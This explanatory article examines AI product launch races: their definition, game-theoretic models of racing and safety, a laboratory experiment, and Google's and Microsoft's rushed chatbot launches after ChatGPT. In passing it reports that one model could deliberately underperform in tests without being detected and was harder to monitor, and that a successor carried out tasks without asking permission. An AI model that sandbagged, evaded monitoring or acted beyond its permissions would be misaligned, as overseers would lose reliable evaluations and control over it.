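# Race dynamics in AI product launches: causes, goals, capability assessment and effects

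## What a launch race is and what critics say is wrong with it

In a launch race, companies base the date or content of a release on what a rival has done or is about to do, and not only on whether their own product is ready. The pacesetter is the company whose release the others respond to. The best-known case in artificial intelligence (AI) began in November 2022, when OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT and Google hurried to answer it. By 2026 releases were frequent. In July, four companies released four leading models within seventeen days, by the dates in 商傳媒's *AI戰場白熱化* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. It is harder than headlines suggest to tell whether such a cluster is a race, and people who agree that it is one still disagree about whether it does harm.

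ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a huge set of numbers called weights that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The same model can write software and, as an "agent", carry out long tasks using a browser and other tools. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Lawmakers wanted a definition that was easier to check, so *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and any later adjustment. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Ability is therefore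 a better basis for the definition, though it is much harder to measure.

In December 2026, the US companies at or close behind the frontier include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (Gemini), Meta and SpaceXAI (Grok), which many reports still call xAI. Their Chinese competitors include Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### From training to release

A model goes through several steps before it reaches the public, and a race can reduce the time spent on any of them. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which is called pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high grade. Kaplan explains that this second stage is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

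The company then evaluates the model. Its capability assessment is the evidence it has, when it decides to release the model, about what the model can and cannot do. Some of that evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and some comes from tests for dangerous abilities. In one example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to the model, and testers measure how much the access raises their success rate. The company's safety framework, its published rules on which abilities require which safeguards, determines what happens next. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which those rules require stronger safeguards.

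By release day the company also publishes a system card, a document that reports its tests and the known risks. California requires such a report for every new frontier model and accepts a system card as one. But the company may publish it with the model, and the law sets no minimum time for testing, so the company still chooses the release date.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 went through all of this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly inside the company and monitors it for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools. The overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than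 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in adversarial tests it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations had access on the first day, and paying users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The head start was meant to let businesses fix their weak spots, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, according to Parekh's *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google* (2026). Fable is available to everybody, while Mythos, which has looser restraints, is for vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Moonshot restricts access the least of the three. It publishes the weights of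 its Kimi models, after which nobody can recall them.

### The counterfactual test

A release belongs to a launch race only if the company would have released something different, or released it on a different day, had its rival not existed. Two launches can fall close together without being part of a race.

A launch can be tested for racing by asking whether its date or content would have been different if the rival had not released a product and nobody had expected it to. The company, its money and its unfinished work are assumed to stay the same. Imagining that the rival never existed would make the test too broad, because any firm with competitors would be different without them. Without Anthropic, for example, OpenAI would have had different staff, different customers and perhaps a different product.

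ChatGPT seems to be a clear case of a launch hurried by a rival. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to fast-track a competing product, and that ChatGPT came out two weeks later. The account came from four people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters, and it is good evidence because it concerns the reason for the decision. Release dates alone are much weaker evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's latest model, which fits a hurried reply and a plan made months before equally well.

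Launch races also vary in degree. A company that releases a finished product a day early to share the press coverage is in a launch race, and so is one that cuts two months of testing. Only the second has given up anything users would miss. A launch race is therefore not harmful by definition, and any claim that one is harmful needs a separate argument.

Four other things look like launch races and often occur alongside them.

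Fast technical progress would produce frequent releases even from a monopolist, because a company whose models improve faster has more to release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to "reasoning" models.

In a price war, companies compete on what they charge. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5, and within hours OpenAI released two cheaper models related to Astra. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, points out that none of the three models was a frontier model in the sense of a major step up in ability. A price war can also be a launch race, if one company's price cut leads another to launch a cheap model sooner, but companies can cut prices without launching anything.

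States also race, with different stakes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers officials who might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because lagging behind a rival seems worse. Such reasoning can protect the companies' race from regulation, but it does not determine when a chatbot goes on sale.

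A launch race is hardest to distinguish from the race to train models that stay in-house. Axios reported that, days after Astra came out, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, still unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that same week, accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His complaint would still apply if neither company launched another product. The training race is also less visible than the launch race. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside these labs.

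### Three hard cases

Chance alone would produce some same-day launches. If two companies each make twenty releases a year that the press notices, and each picks its dates independently from 250 working days, the expected number of shared days is 20 × 20 ÷ 250, or 1.6 a year. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an interface that builds charts, forms and small tools to suit the task, and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model. A Chinese business report, *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026), reads the pair as a sign that the two firms' products are diverging. Anthropic had said two weeks earlier that Haiku 5.5 would follow within weeks, which suggests that the shared date was a coincidence but doesn't show who chose the exact day or why.

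Launches minutes apart are harder to attribute to coincidence. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* that OpenAI released a coding model on 5 February 2026, minutes after Anthropic released its own. Since nobody can build a model in minutes, Anthropic's launch, or advance word of it, can have affected only when OpenAI released a finished model.

A launch timed to a company's own annual conference passes the test as far as the date goes, since the conference would have taken place anyway. The launch can still be rushed, but any deadline can cause haste, so haste alone does not prove a race. Nor does a conference force a release. OpenAI held back its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before its developer conference in September 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). It instead offered an always-on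 agent and GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), a Chinese account of that week, mentions the view that Sol was an emergency public-relations measure. Nothing in the public record settles whether OpenAI added Sol because Anthropic had just cut its own prices, but if it did, the content of the launch was part of a race even though the date was not.

The last case is a hurried announcement of a product that ships months later. The question then applies separately to the announcement and the release. A company may rush its announcement to keep customers from signing with a rival, then take all the time it needs to finish the product. An early announcement also need not be a response to a rival. Google had said by July 2026 that Gemini 4 would arrive towards the end of the year, and 新智元's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026) describes it as already out at the start of November.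 Staged releases also have more than one date to consider. Astra had one date for the first organisations and another for subscribers, and a rival could have influenced either.

### The charge

Critics of AI launches press different parts of a case that, put together, looks like this:

1. Rivals, and not readiness, set the release dates.
2. The goal of the race is unclear.
3. The companies do not know what their models can do.
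4. The products do not answer a known user need, meaning a task or problem that people have whether or not the product exists.
5. Therefore the quality of products, safety and learners suffer.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other companies come under pressure to respond with their own releases, often cutting short the safety evaluations they had planned. A second criticism, more a popular complaint than a scholarly thesis, is that the race has no end. On this view, nobody has a reason to stop and check. Fawaz, writing in a student newspaper at the American University of Beirut, describes a "shifting finish line" and a run of models that promise to be bigger and faster but are not always meaningfully so.

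The third premise is partly about measurement. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a claim such as "this model was a big leap" needs a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer, and that no such scale exists for AI. A benchmark score is related to ability but isn't the same thing. Astra can also underperform undetected, so a low score might not mean a weak model.

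The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in 2024 that Google and Microsoft had put AI into everything in a "panicked race", without asking which products would benefit. He criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for building models and neglecting products, though he said this was starting to change. OpenAI, for example, had taken six months to release a ChatGPT app for the iPhone.

The conclusion follows from the first premise only if a company with more time would have spent it on testing and repair, and if that work would have succeeded. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, expected firms to go beyond neglect and to release and promote models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were probable. Students use the same general chatbots as everyone else, so faults missed in a rushed launch reach their schoolwork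 too. A tool that gives finished answers may also please a student who learns nothing from it.

### The defence

Defenders of fast release argue that nothing unusual is happening, since firms in most industries watch one another and time their products accordingly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reviews the classic economic models of patent races, in which competition can speed up innovation and lead firms to move early. A rival may also push a company to release a useful product it would otherwise have held back. Reuters' judgement that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic can be read as praise. A company can also behave sensibly without a final goal, and most manage with the aim of winning and keeping customers.

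Defenders respond to the criticism that companies don't know what their models can do by arguing that public use reveals things tests miss. Millions of people will try things that no test designer thought of, and a company that waited for complete knowledge would never release a model. Companies can also use what they learn to test later models. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra partly on difficult requests from real use of its products. California's legislators accepted a version of this argument when they set up a system for reporting incidents after release. The argument also partly answers the criticism about user need, since people may discover what such a general tool is good for only once they have it.

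Buyers have benefited from lower prices. Anthropic cut the price of Haiku by 90% for requests of ordinary length, and OpenAI priced its September models at half the promotional price it was already charging for GPT-5.6. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-spending firm Ramp, told Nolan that technology markets have traditionally worked this way. He also thinks the price war is making it harder for both companies to profit, which is a worry for their investors.

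Finally, defenders deny that releasing models quickly has to make them less safe. A company that causes a disaster invites regulation and loses customers, and one contributor to the study of 272 experts thought developers would want to avoid an AI "Three Mile Island" for that reason. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, although it came out within hours of OpenAI's models, went through the most rigorous alignment testing in the company's history (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) and that outside groups also evaluated it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to the account that Reece (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*. The conference was a day away, and Anthropic's cheaper model was already on the market.

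## Why a rival's release can bring a company's own forward

OpenAI took a commercial risk when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers who tried Anthropic's model in the meantime might never have come back. The size of that risk depends on whether early customers stay. First-mover advantage is the lasting gain a company gets from releasing before its rivals, so customers who leave after a fortnight add very little to it.

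Habit is the most obvious source of advantage for a company that releases first. People learn how to phrase requests to a particular chatbot, build up a history of conversations and stop looking at alternatives. Defaults can be stronger still, because keeping them takes no decision. Once a business has built one company's model into its software, the model stays until somebody replaces it. A company with many users also collects data on what people ask for and where the model fails, which it can use to train and test the next one. Less directly, a company that appears to be winning attracts engineers and investors, whose work and money go into the next model.

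Investors can react to a headline in a day, but customers take months to form habits. A one-week lead might therefore help a company raise money without helping it keep its customers.

A company whose rival releases first fears losing the advantages the rival gains, and it can't tell in advance how much it will lose by waiting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions the worry that a firm that slows down simply lets a faster rival take its place. A cautious company can also argue that if the rival is going to release a careless product anyway, delay won't protect the public from it. Delay will only give the rival more customers, along with money that the cautious company would have spent on safety research. This argument is suspiciously convenient, since it lets a company describe the profitable choice as the responsible one, but it can be correct.

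### A game with two companies

Suppose that two companies each have a product almost ready. Each can ship it early or spend another three months testing. The market is worth 100, and the companies split it evenly if they act alike. If one ships early while the other tests, the early one gets f and the other gets the remaining 100 − f. Shipping early also costs a company h in expected harm, which covers refunds, lawsuits and lost trust, plus whatever weight its managers give to hurting other people. One company's payoffs are then:

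| | Rival tests | Rival ships early |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 50 | 100 − f |
| Company ships early | f − h | 50 − h |

Shipping early is better against a rival that tests if f − h is more than 50, and against a rival that ships early if 50 − h is more than 100 − f. Both conditions rearrange to f > 50 + h. When this holds, shipping early "dominates", meaning that it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Testing dominates when f is less than 50 + h, so in either case the company doesn't have to guess what its rival is planning.

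Suppose h is 15, which puts the line at 65, and f is 80. A company that ships early gets 65 instead of 50 if its rival tests, and 35 instead of 20 if its rival ships early too. So both ship early and get 35 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had tested. Neither gains market share, and shipping early produces only harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise.

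Now suppose f is 60 and everything else stays the same. If its rival tests, a company gets 45 by shipping early and 50 by testing. If its rival doesn't test, it gets 35 by shipping early and 40 by testing. Both companies therefore test and keep 50 each, without any agreement or regulator, even though their managers are as greedy as before.

Caution alone does not get a company out of the trap. Suppose one company worries more about harm and sets h at 25. Its line is then 75, so it still ships early at f = 80. If it sets h at 35, it will wait and test, but it will end up with 20 while its less worried rival ends up with 65. Most of the customers will have gone to the careless company's product, which is the outcome the cautious company feared.

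The result changes if a company's early release also hurts its rival. Suppose each early release still does 15 of harm, but half of it falls on the other company, perhaps because a scandal puts people off chatbots in general. Each company now counts only 7.5 of the harm it causes, and the line drops to 57.5. At f = 60, where both companies used to test, they now ship early and each end up with 35. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the uncounted harm to the rival the "hazard externality".

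Shared harm can also work the other way. Suppose a single accident would reduce each company's payoff by 15, whether one or both shipped early. At f = 60, a company does better by testing if its rival tests (50 versus 45). If its rival ships early, it does better by shipping early too (35 versus 25), since it will suffer the harm from the accident anyway. This is what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which both companies testing and both shipping early are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

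*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, makes this argument about the race to build superintelligence. In its model, pausing is a stable outcome if the chance of losing control of the AI is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad the disaster would be. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. An ordinary chatbot launch doesn't carry that kind of risk, so the argument applies more to training races than to release dates. But a launch can be a stag hunt if one company's scandal would lead to strict regulation of the whole industry.

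### Pre-emption

The game allows only two dates, but real companies can choose any day, which makes the pressure worse. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that each decide when to adopt a new technology, and its result applies to product launches with little change.

Suppose the ideal launch date is in December, when the company that launches first would earn 60 and the other would earn 30. The company that expects 30 would do better to launch first in November, even if that earns only 55. Its rival can anticipate this and prefers October. The dates keep moving earlier until launching first earns no more than launching second, which in this example is 30. At that point neither company has a reason to launch before the other, and the leader has lost its whole advantage by launching too early. Fudenberg and Tirole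 call this "rent equalization" (a rent, here, is extra profit).

The threat of a rival's launch is enough to cause this, which fits reports that OpenAI fast-tracked ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. The result holds for two firms, but not necessarily for more. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from pre-empting is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late, which corresponds to a low f in the worked game.

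Pre-emption also removes the value of waiting for information. A company that isn't sure its product works would normally do well to delay, since it can still cancel the launch. Tan's *The Suicide Region* begins with a similar puzzle about states. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts delay, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan explains this as a pre-emption game.

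Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a company that is behind will give up under some conditions, and that even a tiny head start can leave the leader with a monopoly. This depends on whether the laggard can "leapfrog", or take the lead without first catching up step by step. The cluster of releases in July 2026 suggests that AI companies can, so the theory gives little reason to expect this race to end because one of them drops out.

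### Copying a rival's decision

Pre-emption explains why a company might launch before its rival, but it explains less well why a company that has already lost first place would rush out its own product. One explanation is that its managers are protecting their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know, even though this is wasteful for everyone else.

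The model has two managers who decide one after the other whether to invest. Each receives a private signal, good or bad, about whether the investment will succeed. Smart managers get informative signals and dumb ones get noise, but nobody knows which managers are smart. Employers judge each manager's ability by comparing the decision with the outcome. Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would copy only if smart managers made the same mistakes, because a manager who was wrong along with the other would then look unlucky instead of stupid. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, showed that copying generally occurs without this assumption, which is needed only in a special case.

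An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose everybody starts out thinking that a chatbot launch has a 60% chance of success, and that an average manager's signal is right 65% of the time. The first manager gets a good signal and launches. The second gets a bad one. The two signals cancel out, so the chance of success is back to 60%. Since employers think well of managers whose decisions match the outcome, the second manager launches too, and would have done so with either signal. Suppose also that success earns 10 and failure loses 20. A launch earns about 2 on average given only the first manager's good signal, but loses 2 on average given both signals, so the second manager launches at an expected loss.

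A follower may also copy a rival's launch because it reasonably treats the launch as evidence that the technology works or that customers want it. Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish this "statistical" herding, in which investors try to make as much money as they can, from herding to protect a reputation. Only reputational herding requires executives to care more about how a decision looks than about whether it is profitable. Both kinds produce a cluster of launches after the leader's, so release dates can't show which one occurred.

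### Racing to the precipice

None of these models covers safety in much detail. The best-known model that does is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It concerns a race to build the first very powerful AI, with everything at stake, so it applies to launch races only by analogy.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

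When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with μ, because a larger μ makes skill matter more to the result than corner-cutting does.

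The surprise comes when the teams know more. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the danger comes instead from the leader, which has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead when a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that it was never more dangerous for teams to know no one's capabilities, including their own, than to have private or public knowledge of them. Private knowledge can be safer than public knowledge, but the reverse is true when enmity and μ are both low.

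Fudenberg and Koh conclude that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build up a large lead before its rival notices and responds. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, and both risk a disaster that would end their profits whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race if the risk is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either in between.

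The two results differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions only once, so they can use knowledge to learn whom they have to beat but not to respond to one another. AI companies release products repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to the long run. The 2013 model may still describe the last few weeks before a launch, when a company learns that a rival's model is slightly better and has to decide whether to finish testing.

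Other recent work tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from competition. Gan models three labs that would complete the period of fastest progress in 18 months if they raced and in 69 months if they followed a common rule. In this model, racing makes a catastrophe much more likely. Removing competition for the commercial prize closes more than 90% of the gap between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if that chance is 25%. These shares depend on whether competition or the shared hazard is removed first. Averaged over both orders, competition's share falls to 65% and 44%, respectively.

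These numbers depend on an assumption about how fast labs race, because Gan did not measure how strongly real labs respond to the prize. He assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The preference for earlier profits and the shared hazard together provided less than a tenth of the incentive needed, and he set the contest to supply the rest. The calculation therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize must be if labs are racing that fast, but it doesn't test whether they are.

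In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) raise the possibility that when a market has more than a certain number of firms, they will race to build human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still make sense because a firm that stays out would also suffer from a disaster caused by a rival.

### What people do in a laboratory race

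The models assume that players calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) tested what people do when they face a similar choice. The experiment paired participants, recruited online, as rival technology companies. Every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

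The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the version of the game. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% version ran a 30% risk.

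Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions before they collected any data, and neither held up. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's taste for gambling, which they measured beforehand, to predict their choices. It didn't. They added the 10% version later, and there the figure was 64%, a modest difference from the other two. (One caption in the paper has this difference backwards, but its summary statistics are clear.)

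The findings about racing come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after seeing these results, of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponent's last move. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, a participant's odds of playing Unsafe (the chance of playing it divided by the chance of not playing it) were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. A participant who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would now choose it roughly 65 to 70% of the time.

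People who are behind may well take more risks than people who are ahead, but the experiment's evidence for this is much weaker, despite the paper's title. In the most detailed model, each step of lead multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by 0.74, but only when both players had just played Safe, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). When the model omits the participant's first-round move, the effect is smaller and no longer significant. When the participant had just played Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with each step of lead multiplying the odds by about 1.2.

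The design also gave players a strong incentive to hurry a little. In a nine-round game against somebody who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize by half a step. Even in the 90% version, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. This may partly explain why people played much the same way at 60% and 90%. It also means that the results apply to races in which the smallest lead wins the whole prize. And since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show that people with rivals are less careful than people without them.

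### Does being first pay?

The argument depends on f, and there are good reasons to doubt that f is usually high. Latecomers have an advantage if a product gets better the longer a company works on it. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) added this possibility to the pre-emption model. In some cases of the resulting model, the firms still rush. In others, one firm enters at the date that suits it best, with a simple product, and has the market to itself for a while. The other keeps working, enters later with a better product and earns more over its lifetime than the first.

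In the worked example, the second outcome occurs only if customers differ enough in how much they value quality. That seems true of AI, where some customers want the best model at any price and others want the cheapest one that works. But each firm in the model launches only once, while an AI company that waits three months to release a better product may find that its rival has also released a better one.

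Google's recovery is the best-known evidence that a late start can be overcome. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites earlier figures for businesses' spending on language models, in which Google's share rose from 7% in 2023 to 21% in 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 40%, while that of OpenAI, which started the boom, fell from 50% to 27%. But Google had advantages that most latecomers lack, including enormous sums of money, its own chips, and a search engine and a phone operating system through which it could put its chatbot in front of people. Its recovery shows that a rich company can survive being late, but a start-up might not, and even Google might have done better by going first.

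The same source reports that only 11% of business teams had changed their provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing provider. Despite this apparently strong habit, the shares moved a long way, because businesses tend to add a second provider and keep the first. A company can therefore keep nearly all of its early customers and still lose its lead if most new spending goes elsewhere.

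Some customers adopt new models very quickly. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied daily usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can reach hundreds of models. After each of three releases in early 2025, developers took up the new model fast, and demand levelled off within a few weeks. This was true even of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had not been known for leading models. Popular apps also used several companies' models at once. If customers will try the best new model within weeks of its release, a company that releases its model a month late loses about a month of sales.

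But Fradkin also found loyalty that neither price nor test scores could explain. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower on a coding benchmark, 60% against 73%, yet developers kept using it heavily. Most of its customers had come from the previous Claude model. They may have stayed out of habit, or because Claude was better in ways the benchmark missed. The difference matters for the race because a company benefits from having been early only if customers stay out of habit. OpenRouter is a marketplace built to make switching easy, so its users are probably less attached to one provider than most people are. Neither Fradkin's data nor the business figures cover people who use ChatGPT in its own app, where habit is probably strongest.

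Followers can also copy. Once ChatGPT was out, every competitor could see that people wanted such a product, which features they used and what went wrong in public, all without paying to find out. Where a company publishes its weights, others can build on the model itself. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every lab immediately publishes what it learns about capabilities. No lab can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying, and in Gan's analysis the labs slow down to the pace that is best for them jointly. Real companies keep much of their research private and publish the rest late. Still, the easier a product is to copy, the lower f should be.

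The value of f probably varies between releases. People had months to get into the habit of using the first good chatbot, and its name became almost a synonym for the technology. A routine model update released a week before a rival's has no such opportunity. On this evidence, the pressure to be first makes most sense for new kinds of product and least for routine upgrades, which make up most releases.

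But companies act on what they believe f is, and they may be wrong. Suppose f is really 60 but both companies think it is 80. Both ship early and get 35, when they could both have tested and kept 50. They are unlikely to discover their mistake, because when both ship early they split the market evenly, and neither learns how little it would have lost by waiting.

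## Whether AI companies' release dates follow their rivals'

A company that overrates the advantage of being first has a reason to hurry, but that doesn't prove that any company hurried. To show that a company changed its launch date because of a rival, we need to know what it had planned before the rival acted, and companies seldom publish such plans. Internal documents are the best substitute because they weren't written for the public. An executive's public statement is weaker evidence, and the timing of launches alone is weaker still.

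By that standard, rivals affected some of the best-known launches since 2022. The documented changes in timing were small, ranging from 15 minutes to a few weeks. The evidence is stronger that competition changed how companies review their products.

### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. From August 2022, it gave consumers limited access to its language model, LaMDA, through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said that the company had planned a full release by the end of that year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. If so, Google had planned to launch at about the same time as OpenAI, without being prompted by ChatGPT's release, and missed its date. But Google had dismissed Lemoine in July 2022, so he may not have known whether the plan was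 still in place when ChatGPT came out in November.

ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days. Google then issued a "code red" about launching AI products and proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing and reducing their possible harms. In a presentation seen by The New York Times, Google also said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take and find ways for product teams to conduct their own reviews. Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.

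An internal document written weeks after a rival's launch is about the best evidence available on this question. But this one concerns Google's procedures and doesn't include an original launch date to compare with a revised one.

Google's earlier slowness was partly commercial. Employees had sent memos for years about adding chat to the search engine, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, but a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, thought Google had lacked a business reason to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT might now have given it one by threatening its core business.

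The evidence about Meta is weaker, because neither of the two people who described its reviews identified a launch whose date changed. One employee said colleagues had circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, answered that the company always looked for efficient reviews but that its priority was to make the right decisions.

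Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot inside its Bing search engine the next day. Google's announcement included a video in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Reuters spotted the mistake, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February (Bove, 2023, *A robot’s $100 billion error*).

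The fall of nearly 8% seems too large a reaction to one wrong answer about a telescope. Investors may also have feared that Google might lose its dominance in search, since they had seen Microsoft's product the day before and Google was holding an event in Paris that same Wednesday.

The mistake suggests that Google announced Bard before checking it properly. A Google spokesperson told Bove that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week". Bard's public release came about six weeks after Microsoft's event, so Google rushed the announcement more than the release. Even so, two Google reviewers tried to stop the release in March because they believed Bard generated inaccurate and dangerous statements.

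Bing made errors too. In Microsoft's demonstration, it misstated the operating margin of the clothing company Gap, as the engineer Dmitri Brereton pointed out a week later. In long conversations with early users, it produced hostile messages or declarations of love, and on 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns.

Microsoft was planning a chatbot before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have given it the idea. A New York Times investigation, based on internal documents and 15 current and former employees, reported that Microsoft employees warned in documents about the technology behind the planned chatbot ten months before Google's reviewers objected, which puts the warning around May 2022. The investigation also found that ChatGPT's success made Microsoft and Google more willing to take risks. The blog post *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over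 Caution!* excerpts the investigation at length.

The same excerpt quotes an email by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, who thought it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. In his view, whoever launches first when the industry turns to a new technology wins in the long run "just because they got started first", and a lead of a few weeks can be enough. The email clearly shows that a Microsoft executive believed in first-mover advantage, but Schillace wrote it in March 2023, after Bing's launch, so it isn't evidence of why Bing came out when it did.

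### OpenAI as the follower

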